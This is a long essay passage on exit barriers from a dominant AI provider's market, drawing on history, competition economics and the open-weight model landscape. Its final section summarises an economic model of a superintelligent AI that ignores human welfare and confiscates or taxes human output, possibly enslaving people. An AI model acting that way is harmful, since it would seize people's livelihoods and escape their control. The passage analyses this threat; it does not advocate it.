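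The Amish have stayed together while trading with outsiders. Farmland in places such as Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has become too expensive for many young couples, and in several of the largest settlements most households no longer live by farming. They build houses and make furniture for outsiders, and in northern Indiana many work in factories that make recreational vehicles. They also use ordinary hospitals and buy steel, fuel and medicines. American law helps by excusing many of them from social security taxes and, since a Supreme Court decision in 1972, by allowing their children to leave school early. They have no army or police of their own and rely on the country around them to protect their land. A group without a shared religion would find it much harder to copy them, and a dominant AI provider might not want to buy what the group made.

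### Equal pay on the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim, communities that owned property in common and traditionally paid all members alike, had more trouble with departures. Equal sharing is attractive insurance for people who don't know what they will be able to earn, but it costs skilled members more as outside wages rise. Ran Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* (2008) found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, but that a kibbutz's wealth discouraged them from leaving because they could not take their share of the common property.

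Suppose half the members of a kibbutz produce 30 a year, half produce 10, and they share equally, so each receives 20. The productive members could earn 30 outside. If the kibbutz owns houses, a factory and a pool worth 12 a year to each member, staying gives them 32 and they remain. If debts reduce that benefit to 6, staying gives them only 26 and they leave. As they leave, the average falls and the next most productive members have more reason to follow.

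A financial crisis in the 1980s had much this effect, and it hit some kibbutzim harder than others. Abramitzky found that the richer ones kept more members and stayed closer to equal pay, and that stronger ideology also helped. Many of the others survived as communities by paying members according to their work, which meant giving up some of the equality that had defined them. The valley faces a similar choice, because keeping the farmer who could earn 160 outside may require paying her more than the bookkeeper.

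The kibbutzim also relied on the state and outside markets throughout. They leased their farmland from public bodies, sold most of what they produced to outsiders, and got help with their debts from the government and the banks after the crisis. Both the Amish and the kibbutzim kept members partly through things that people could not take with them if they left. For the Amish these were family and faith, which kept their value when money was short, unlike the shared factories of the kibbutzim.

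### Selling work as human-made

People who want to keep a market for human work can also try to persuade outsiders to pay for it. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation of American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. A writer registers the book and signs an agreement that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling correction. The Not By AI badge, which people put on websites and artworks, is for work that the maker judges to be at least 90 per cent human-made. Both depend mainly on the maker's honesty. Checking drafts or interviewing the maker would be more convincing but expensive for a cheap product, and software that claims to recognise AI writing sometimes flags human writing and misses AI writing.

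Physical services are easier to check, because a customer can see who cuts her hair. For other goods, a label is useful only if cheating is rare. When buyers can't tell honest labels from false ones, they will pay only a little extra for any labeled good, so the honest makers, who have higher costs, drop out first.

In experiments, people often rate the same picture lower when they are told that AI made it. This suggests some demand for human work, though rating a picture is free and buying one is not. The extra amount a buyer must pay for human work also grows as AI lowers the price of the alternative. If a human-made chair costs 100 and a factory chair costs 80, a customer who likes to support carpenters pays 20 extra to do so. If AI brings the factory chair down to 10, she must pay 90 extra. She may be richer by then and willing to pay it. But the carpenter's income then depends on customers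 who do well in the AI economy, and if they lose their own jobs, being human-made will not help his chairs sell.

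## Leaving one provider by using other AI

The valley's carpenter would depend less on sympathetic customers if he could use AI without buying it from the dominant provider. The households could buy from a rival, run an open-weight model, or share a model built by a public body. A model of their own would raise their fallback income because they could still use it to plan harvests, diagnose illness and keep accounts after leaving, whereas a rival would help them only while it was willing to sell to them.

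### The market in late 2026

As of December 2026, no company has a monopoly on advanced AI. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Anthropic's share of business use of language models in April at 32 per cent, OpenAI's at 25 per cent and Google's at 20 per cent. These shares cover access through an API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Anthropic's share was about 12 per cent in 2023, so the ranking can change within a few years.

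Still, few companies share this market. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The squared shares of the three largest companies alone total 2,049, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under American merger guidelines. Households that disliked one company's terms could try the other two, but switching would help little if all three imposed similar terms.

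The companies also depend on the same suppliers, and sometimes on each other. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, although SpaceX sells a rival model, Grok. A valley that left Grok for Anthropic's model, Claude, might still pay SpaceX indirectly.

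### How far open-weight models trail

Once the households had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer could not raise the price or switch it off. The model would be somewhat worse than the best ones for sale, and researchers usually express the difference as a lag. They take an open model's test score and find the earliest date on which a closed model scored as high. By this method, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists other measurements:

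| Published | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |

The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. That would turn four months into nearly eight, close to the lags on the two specialised tests. The post also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from hosting companies, some of which may serve the models badly.

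The leaders can also be far ahead in capability even when the lag in time is short. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index yaroslavvb chose, the best closed model scored 60. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap on its own index at 8 points. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

A model from last spring would probably be good enough for most of the valley's work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Being half a year behind matters more to a workshop that competes with outsiders who use the newest model, or to anyone defending a computer network against attackers who use it.

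The lag also stays short only if developers keep publishing open models. Alibaba and Meta became known for open models, but Epoch AI's May data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API. If every developer stopped publishing open models, the households could keep the model they had, but it would fall further behind each month.

### What it would cost to run one

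A large open model needs a server with about eight high-end chips. At $3 an hour per chip, in the range cloud companies have charged in recent years, renting one for a year costs about $210,000. The valley's thousand households would each pay about $210 a year.

AI models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. If the server can generate 2,000 tokens a second and is busy a quarter of the time, it generates about 43 million a day. That is about 11,000 words for each of 3,000 residents, which is plenty for asking questions and drafting letters. But a program that works through accounts or computer code by itself can use a million tokens a day, so about forty such programs would use up the server's daily output.

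The valley would also want a second server in case the first one failed, and perhaps two engineers at $150,000 each. A larger population could share both more efficiently:

| | Valley of 3,000 people | Country of 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in regular use | 1 | 333 |
| Spare servers | 1 | 33 |
| Engineers | 2 | 50 |
| Cost per year | $720,000 | About $85 million |
| Cost per person | $240 | $85 |

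These are rough estimates, and rental prices can change quickly. Households with modest needs could spend much less. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

Owning a server would be cheaper than renting one. A $350,000 server that lasted five years would cost $70,000 a year, plus about $13,000 a year for electricity. It would also keep working if the cloud companies refused to deal with the valley. But the households would still have to import replacement chips or buy spares early.

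They would need security updates too, because a local model does not protect the software it runs alongside. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An attacker could do this with the same open model the valley relied on, so the valley's two engineers would have to install updates quickly.

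The model also learns nothing new after its developer finishes training it. A clinic could give the model new medical articles if the clinic could still get them. The clinic would also need its patient records. If these were on the provider's servers in a format that only the provider's software could read, copying them out might cost more than running the model.

### When a provider competes with its customers

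A firm in the valley might sell clinic software that is built on the provider's model and competes with the provider's own clinic software. The provider could charge the firm a reasonable fee but give it slower answers or fewer features than its own product gets. This is a form of *vertical foreclosure*, in which a company uses its control of something its rivals need to weaken them. Besanson uses an economic model with only one AI provider to work out when this is profitable.

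In the model, a product's quality depends on the AI service behind it and on its maker's own work:

quality = α × AI service + (1 − α) × maker's effort

Here α is the share of quality that comes from the AI. The provider wins customers if its own product gets better service than its rivals'. But rivals with poor service may close or move to another AI company, and the provider then loses their fees. The provider gives its own product better service when

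α × *m* × *S* × [(1 − *S*) + *s*] > *p* × ρ × η ÷ *q*

The left side is the gain from winning customers, where *m* is the provider's profit margin on its own product, *S* is that product's market share and *s* is each rival's share. The right side is the loss of fees, where *p* is the fee a rival pays, ρ is the probability that it keeps doing business with the provider and *q* is the quality of service it gets. The symbol η measures how strongly rivals react to a change in that quality. If η is 0.5, a 1 per cent drop in service quality lowers ρ by about 0.5 per cent.

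For example, let α be 0.8, *m* be 1, *S* be 0.5, *s* be 0.1, *p* be 0.1 and ρ be 0.7. On Besanson's assumption about the cost of good service, the gap in service equals the left side minus the right. If market shares and ρ stay fixed, the provider's choices depend on η as follows:

| Rivals' reaction (η) | Service for its own product | Service for rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
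| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Routing software makes it easier for a firm to switch between AI providers. It connects the firm's product to several companies' models and sends each request to whichever model is cheapest, fastest or best at the task. If the provider slows its answers to the clinic firm, the firm can send its requests elsewhere without rewriting its product, and the provider loses the fees almost at once. Besanson expects this to weaken the provider's incentive to discriminate, but less so where a product depends on one model's special features or on a version the firm has trained further for its own use.

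The provider may also treat the firm well until the firm depends on it. If the firm makes 50 a year with good service, could make 45 with another AI company, and would have to spend 20 to switch, the provider can worsen the service until the firm makes only 25. A monopolist can similarly raise its fee when leaving is expensive.

Routing software doesn't help when the provider keeps its best model to itself or sells it only to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at computer security than Anthropic's public models. Besanson considers this restriction defensible because Anthropic explained it, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promised a wider release once it had adequate safeguards. A provider with worse motives could restrict access in the same way to keep its customers on weaker models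 permanently.

Routing can even favour the provider if the provider owns the routing software. For example, an AI assistant that books appointments for patients could send them to clinics that use the provider's software. In Besanson's model, this favouritism is greater when the provider's margins are high, customers are inattentive and outsiders find it hard to check the assistant's choices.

Besanson also gives illustrative gaps for real companies, including 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, but the published formula cannot produce them. With his values for Google (including an α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side cannot exceed about 0.084, whatever the market shares. He notes that nobody has systematically measured such gaps in public data. The model therefore helps explain what strengthens or weakens the incentive, but it is not evidence that these companies give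 their customers worse service.

### When a provider cuts off a customer

Providers sometimes withdraw service openly. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owner.

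OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, and said it would not supply any future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

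Cursor could have coped better than most customers. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of its traffic, and Anthropic promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor on the day of the announcement. Cursor had also already released a model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceX's AI division, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). Individual developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts.

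The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. The agreement also adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

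Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, while SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in its new product and perhaps rent data centres to OpenAI. If that is right, OpenAI reversed its decision because both companies had something to offer. A valley of 3,000 people would have much less to offer.

Other customers did lose access. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's use of Claude. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal tests before a major launch. AI Central notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models. This rule is unlikely to affect an ordinary household, but a valley that used Claude's answers to train its own model could lose access while it still needed Claude.

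### Governments that changed supplier or built a model

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's software, and its progress gives some idea of how long such a change takes. In April 2024 its government decided to move about 30,000 computers from Microsoft Office to the free program LibreOffice. Moving more than 40,000 mailboxes to a different email system took about six months and ended in October 2025. By the end of that year the state had switched nearly 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax offices.

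The state expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees and to spend €9 million on the change in 2026. At that rate, the savings would cover the 2026 spending in about seven months, not counting the time staff need to learn new programs and repair documents. The remaining workplaces still needed Microsoft's programs, mainly because specialist software depended on them, and most of the state's computers still ran Windows.

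Leaving a provider can also fail for political reasons. Munich had moved about 15,000 computers to the free operating system Linux by 2013, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows. A community that leaves an AI provider may likewise have to defend its decision whenever users are unhappy with the new system.

Changing AI models should be easier in one respect, because people give instructions in ordinary language and another model can usually follow them. Replacing everything an organisation has connected to a model is slower. A town hall might have to rebuild the links to its tax records and check that the new model doesn't make different mistakes when handling benefit claims.

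Switzerland has its own model, Apertus, which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and enough detail about the data for others to repeat the work, so anyone can check what went into the model, which isn't possible with most open-weight models. Training the larger version took about 4,000 Nvidia chips roughly three months. At $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $26 million, or $3 per Swiss resident, before salaries and failed experiments.

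Apertus was nevertheless well behind the best commercial models when it came out. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed for training is 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus, with its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, a much stronger Chinese model released in January 2026. The Swiss team used about as much computation for a weaker result, so a country that wanted to keep up would also need better methods and data, and people who know how to use them. It would also have to keep paying for new versions, and Apertus still depends on Nvidia's chips.

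### Whether there will still be several suppliers

Several legal scholars and economists worry that AI is a *natural monopoly*, an industry in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two could. For example, if training a model costs $1 billion and each of 100 million customers costs $10 a year to serve, one company would spend $2 billion in the first year, but two companies that each trained a model would together spend $3 billion. A larger company might also collect more data from its users, use it to improve its model and attract still more users.

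Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that matching the best model a few months later costs far less than building it first. Performance improves slowly as developers add computing power, so a company with much less computing power can come close to the best model's performance. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They also argue that user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely through trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

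Epoch AI's data give this argument some support. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

Catching up may cost more than these comparisons suggest. Goldstein and Salib cite a news report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its best-known model for $294,000. That figure covers only the last stage of training. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at more than $5 million, excluding earlier research. Some followers also save money by training on the answers of leading models, a practice called distillation. If the leaders stop this, followers may take longer to catch up.

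Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. This is reasonable for a study of AI models, but a separate market would need chips and cloud computing as well as models. A dozen free models would be of little use if one company controlled the machines that could run them. A leading provider might also use its own AI to improve the next version so quickly that followers could no longer catch up, in which case the past few years would be a poor guide to future competition.

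### Competition rules and public computing power

Besanson proposes special rules for a provider that competes with customers who would find it hard to leave. The provider would have to give these customers roughly the same service it gives its own products and keep records of how its assistants choose between competing tools. It could not punish customers for using several AI companies. If it restricted its best model, it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for a wider release. Inspectors could compare the service by sending identical requests through the provider's own product and its API at the same time of day.

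Ordinary competition cases are slower, taking five to ten years by Besanson's estimate. The valley's clinic firm could go bankrupt long before it won. Breaking up the provider would remove its reason to favour its own products, but would also end the savings from running the model and the products together, so Besanson treats a breakup as a last resort.

Goldstein and Salib would prefer that governments do nothing about market power in AI for now. They think the industry is competitive and that the prospect of high profits encourages innovation, which price controls could discourage. Their argument is convincing against price controls while several companies compete. It is weaker against equal-service rules, because a firm that has built its product around one model can be stuck with it even in a market with three sellers. Microsoft's decision to add Claude to its office software, where it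 had relied on OpenAI, better supports their side. Besanson attributes Microsoft's willingness to do this to both competition and pressure from regulators.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. It generally limits the notice they must give to two months, requires the old provider to help move their data, and bans switching charges from January 2027. But as Constantin's August article points out, European switching rules don't protect customers whose provider cuts them off. A rule requiring providers to give a year's notice before cutting off a customer would have given Cursor more time than its contract did, though the rule would need an exception for customers who used a model to commit crimes.

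The valley could do some of this without a new law. Many AI companies accept requests in the same format, so the valley's firms could use routing software from the start and test an open model on real work every few months. The households could keep copies of their records in a format any program can read. They could also store the weights of a good open model on an ordinary hard drive. This would cost very little, but the weights would be useless without chips to run the model.

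Competition rules cannot supply those chips. A government could buy servers and let towns, clinics and small firms use them at cost, as many governments already do with supercomputers for scientists. In the earlier estimate, sharing servers and engineers across a million people cut the cost from $240 to $85 per person. But the government would then decide who could use its servers, and a group that wanted to leave the provider against the government's wishes would have to find its own servers.

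## Law, force and taxes that prevent people from leaving

A government that owns a community's servers can refuse to let a group use them and can also forbid the group to leave. A ban on leaving is a control barrier and the price of new tools is a cost barrier, but many obstacles are harder to classify. One test is whether the group could still leave if the provider's terms became much worse.

Suppose a household needs 10 a year to live and could make 20 outside the provider's market. If the provider charges 5 a year for leaving, the household would keep 15, so it will leave once the provider's terms are worth less than 15. The fee is a cost barrier, because the household would still leave if the provider's terms were worth only 11.

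Under a ban, the provider could offer 11 and the household would have to accept. Whoever can lift the ban or grant exceptions decides whether the household leaves. A fee of 12 has the same effect, because the household could not live on the 8 it would keep. The dividing line for this household is a fee of 10, but a fee of 4 would trap a poorer household that could make only 13 outside. The same fee can therefore be a cost barrier for one household and a control barrier for another.

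Sometimes people cannot leave even though nobody has deliberately set up a barrier. A man with diabetes may be unable to leave because only the provider's factory makes insulin, and a tenant may be unable to leave because AI users have outbid him for every plot of land. If the provider can refuse to sell insulin outside its market, it decides whether the man with diabetes can leave, even though no law keeps him there. Repealing a ban or capping a fee would not help him, because he needs a second source of insulin.

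### Powers that nobody has used

The test is harder to apply when the provider can change the barrier. The fee may be 5 today, but the provider might raise it to 12 when the households prepare to leave. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him. By this standard, a fee of 5 is already a control barrier if the provider can raise it whenever it likes. If an enforceable contract fixes the fee for ten years, the households face only a cost barrier during that time.

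Pettit accepts interference when the people affected can make it serve their interests. If the valley's households voted that anyone leaving must first pay a share of the debt on the bridge, and anyone could challenge the bill, the rule would make leaving harder without dominating them. Two of Pettit's critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a power nobody is likely to use takes away very little freedom. Neighbours could gang up on almost anyone, but it would be odd to call everyone with neighbours unfree. Their objection has less force here, because a provider can profit from a power without using it. Households that know the fee could jump to 12 may accept worse terms and never try to leave.

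The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin wrote about people who are legally free to leave but can't in practice. Some liberals had defended religious and cultural groups that treat women unequally by arguing that any member can leave. In a 2002 article on "realistic rights of exit", Okin replied that girls in such groups often get less schooling, marry young and are raised not to imagine another life. A woman who leaves might also lose her family. In the valley, a young man with no trade or savings may be just as unable to leave the provider, even if his contract allows it.

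In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Okin used Hirschman's account of exit to argue that the spouse who would be worse off after a divorce has less say in the marriage. A family may be able to leave the provider's market while one of its members could not leave the family, or could not return to the market alone. The test should therefore apply to each adult, including those who want to leave the parallel human economy. Taken too far, though, the test would count almost every upbringing as a control barrier, because every upbringing makes some lives harder to choose. A reasonable minimum might be that each adult has basic schooling, enough money for the first few months and somewhere to go.

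### Why a stronger party might close the exits

A household that makes 100 a year with the provider's AI and 20 alone will pay a fee of up to 80. If it could not leave, the provider could charge 90, leaving it the 10 it needs to live. Preventing households from leaving is therefore worth up to 10 a year per household, or 10,000 for the valley's 1,000 households. If checkpoints and guards cost 6,000 a year, the provider still gains up to 4,000. A household that could make 60 alone would pay at most 40 if it were free to leave, so trapping it is worth up to 50. The provider therefore gains more from trapping households that could make more on their own.

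Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained Russian serfdom in a similar way. Where good land is free, a landowner must pay a labourer about as much as a peasant family can make on its own farm, which leaves the landowner nothing. Giving all the land to the nobility would not change this, because nobles would bid against one another for workers. A landowner can live without working only if land becomes scarce or peasants lose the right to move. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and a non-working landowning class cannot all exist together, though any two can.

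Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. During that century, Moscow fought long wars and paid many of its soldiers with estates, which were worth little without labour. The conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country to farm it. The smaller landholders wanted the government to stop them. The greatest lords opposed this at first, because they could attract other landowners' peasants by offering protection and privileges. Even the peasants' own villages objected to their leaving, because the people who stayed had to pay the missing peasants' taxes.

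Domar admitted that his model did not explain what governments do. Without a government willing to bind peasants, free land produces family farms, as it did in the American North. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. Domar suggested that landowners could not agree because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. Klein and Ogilvie tested his hypothesis on Bohemia and found that economic conditions helped shape serfdom there, although politics also mattered.

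Domar argued that as a population grows and land becomes scarce, wages fall towards subsistence, until a free labourer costs little more than a serf. Landowners then have no reason to keep people from moving. If AGI labour pushed wages that low, a dominant provider would also gain little by stopping workers from leaving, though it might still want their land.

### Outside options and the use of force

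Better alternatives can also reduce coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who chooses an amount of force before offering a worker a job. They call this force "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. A worker who refuses the job gets the value of her outside option minus the amount of guns. If she could make 20 elsewhere and the employer has 8 units of guns, she will accept any job worth at least 12 to her.

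The employer pays her when the work succeeds and can punish her when it fails. Another unit of guns lets him lower the wage by 1 and increase the punishment by 1 without her leaving. If the work succeeds nine times in ten, he saves 0.9 on average, but if it succeeds only half the time, he saves 0.5. If each additional unit of guns costs 0.1 times the number he already has, he would buy about 9 units in the first case and 5 in the second. Since effort makes success more likely, he uses more force on workers from whom he wants more effort. A worker with a better outside option is more expensive to motivate, so he asks for less effort and has less use for guns.

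Scarce labour therefore has two effects in the model. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercing them more profitable, as Domar thought. It also improves their outside options, as when towns offered work to runaway serfs, and this reduces coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion increases only if the first effect is larger than the second.

The checkpoint example was less hopeful because a checkpoint costs the same whether life beyond it is worth 20 or 60. By contrast, the employer's guns reduce the value of the worker's outside option by a fixed amount, however good that option is. A high fallback income is therefore better protection against someone who must threaten people one at a time than against someone who can close a border. This protection also gives people a reason to improve their fallback in advance. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers who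 expect coercion learn too few skills that are useful to their present employer and too many that are useful elsewhere. Households that feared a ban on leaving might similarly keep up their farming skills.

### Wakefield's price for land

A government can also keep people in wage work by raising the price of land. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English writer, proposed this for Britain's colonies in 1829. He thought that where land was cheap, labourers would leave their employers as soon as they arrived and work for themselves. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx quotes his complaint that so many people in new American settlements wanted their own land that there was no class of labourers to hire.

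Wakefield's remedy was a "sufficient price" for colonial land, high enough to make a labourer work for wages for several years before he could buy any. The colony would spend the proceeds on bringing labourers from Britain to replace those who had saved enough to leave. *Understanding the Gains to Capitalists from Colonization* (Harris and La Croix, 2020) cites an example from the economist Robert Torrens. If a labourer earned 40 shillings a year and saved half, a price of 72 shillings an acre would keep him in wage work for just over three and a half years.

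Harris and La Croix show that investors in land gain because the colony sells less land and brings in more workers than a free market would. In the valley's formula, releasing only half the plots has the same effect as doubling the workforce. The wage would fall from 16 to about 13.9, and the rent of each plot would rise from 4 to about 7. The labourers would still earn more than in Britain, or they would not have come. Marx reached much the same conclusion, and called the price of land a ransom that labourers paid for permission to stop working for wages.

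The history is weaker evidence than Wakefield made it seem. His main example of cheap land ruining a colony was Swan River in Western Australia, founded in 1829, where land cost 1 shilling and 6 pence an acre. Harris and La Croix attribute its troubles mostly to poor soil and promoters who had exaggerated its prospects. Steer notes in *On Systematic Colonization and the Culture of Settler Colonialism* that South Australia was the first colony to try Wakefield's system, in 1836. Its founders had not allowed for the full cost of surveys and administration, and by 1841 the British government had to rescue it and stop the subsidised migration. After settlers found copper, land sales paid for more than 18,000 workers to come between 1845 and 1850. The scheme could evidently supply labour, but this does not show how many of the workers would have bought farms if land had been cheaper.

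Caribbean planters used the same principles after Britain abolished slavery because, according to Lydon (2024), they wanted to keep up production. Wakefield opposed slavery and convict labour. *Letters from Sydney*, a study of his ideas, describes the workforce he planned as "legally free yet structurally dependent".

The price is a cost barrier for Torrens's labourer, since he can leave after a few years even if his employer treats him badly. But if his wages fell until he could save only 5 shillings a year, he would need more than fourteen years, and the government could raise the price again before then. He is dependent on the government from the start by Pettit's standard. The Aboriginal people whose land the colony sold did not have this choice, whatever the price.

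### Taxes that people could pay only in money

Colonial governments in Africa often taxed households by the hut. Suppose a family grows food worth 20 a year and owes a tax of 2. If the collector accepts grain, the family can pay and stay on its farm. If he accepts only coins and nobody nearby buys grain, a family member has to leave to work for wages, even though the harvest is worth ten times the tax.

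In October 1908 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether Africans in British protectorates should pay tax in kind, because some had to travel to distant territories to earn the money. The government answered that practice varied. South African authorities collected the hut tax in money. In Nyasaland, now Malawi, the tax was due in coin, but collectors had some power to accept livestock or produce. People in Uganda and the East Africa Protectorate, most of which is now Kenya, could pay either way, though money was becoming more common.

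Some officials said openly that they wanted the taxes to push people into wage work. Henry Belfield, a governor of the East Africa Protectorate, called taxation the only possible way to make Africans leave their reserves to look for work. The Glen Grey Act, passed in the Cape Colony in 1894, put a tax of ten shillings on men who had worked for wages for less than three months of the year. The authorities barely enforced the tax and abolished it in 1905, so officials' intentions do not prove that such taxes worked.

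The effect of the taxes is hard to separate from the effects of other policies. A farmer near a railway could sell maize and pay the tax without working for a settler. Governments also took land, and South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying or renting most farmland outside reserves that made up about 7 per cent of the country. In Kenya between the wars, settler farms grew more profitable and African real wages fell, yet more Africans came to work on them. This pattern suggests coercion, although the workers came from reserves where trade was growing, and wages seem to have helped some of them start other businesses. Taxes probably pushed many people into wage work at first, especially those with nothing to sell, but taxes cannot explain the whole supply of labour.

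A modern tax could unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. In the United States, a carpenter who repairs a baker's roof in return for bread owes income tax on the bread's value and must pay it in dollars. If the valley's households could earn dollars only by selling to the provider or its customers, they could not leave the provider's market completely. Letting them pay the tax in local work, such as repairing public roads, would remove this barrier at little cost to the government.

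### An AI that can take what people make

Governments and colonial employers could force people to work, but they were not overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Henry Thompson, 2026; not the Thompson who responded to Restrepo) considers an AI that is. The AI gives no weight to human welfare, wants something people produce, and can either buy it or take it. If people can punish theft, and punishing it leaves them better off than tolerating it, the AI buys. Thompson then assumes that no government can punish the AI.

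In his first case, several equally strong AIs control different areas, and people can move some of their production from one to another. If the local AI takes everything, it gets S this year, but people flee and it gets only s in every later year. It can instead skim, taking a smaller amount, T, each year and leaving people enough that they stay. Its choice depends on its discount factor, δ, the present value of one unit received next year. An AI with a δ of 0.9 is indifferent between 90 now and 100 in a year.

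Skimming forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T ÷ (1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now plus s in each later year, or S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by skimming, and the left side is the discounted loss it avoids next year. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least about 0.67.

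| Discount factor (δ) | Value of skimming | Value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |

A discount factor of 0.67 corresponds to an interest rate of 50 per cent a year, so an AI as patient as an ordinary investor would skim rather than take everything. Thompson expects AIs to be more patient than people because they have no natural lifespan. He warns that building AIs to care only about the near future, as some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful one more likely to take everything.

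An AI that can live forever may still be impatient. If it could double its resources every year by investing them, a unit next year would be worth only half a unit today, and it would take everything now. An AI with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 would do the same if it saw a 30 per cent chance each year of losing control of the valley, because its effective discount factor would fall to 0.665. Threatening to remove the AI could therefore make things worse if the removal would come too late to stop the theft.

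In Thompson's second case there are no rivals and people cannot flee. The same formula applies, but s is low because people who lose everything stop producing much. A patient AI therefore taxes them rather than taking everything, as a dictator who expects to stay in power might. With no rivals to undercut it, the AI could also raise the tax. If it could take 70 a year without discouraging production, it would prefer that to taking everything whenever δ is above about 0.33. People would be safer from complete confiscation but would keep only 30 out of 100. Thompson allows that such an AI might enslave people, though he argues that it would feed, treat and educate them if this made them more productive.

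In the third case, the AI meets people only once and has no reason to protect their future output. It would take any surplus, so people produce only enough for themselves. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for goods made later. If ignoring them is worth 20 and the goods are worth 25, the AI pays as long as its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.8 (20 ÷ 25). People deliver the goods because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

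This outcome is fragile, because a stronger AI could take back the advance. The advance is safe only if people can use it up quickly, or if it is something like a vaccination that nobody can take back. People's threat to produce less also works only if they can feed themselves and the AI won't force them to work. The employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model uses force to make people work, and an AI with enough robots might do the same.

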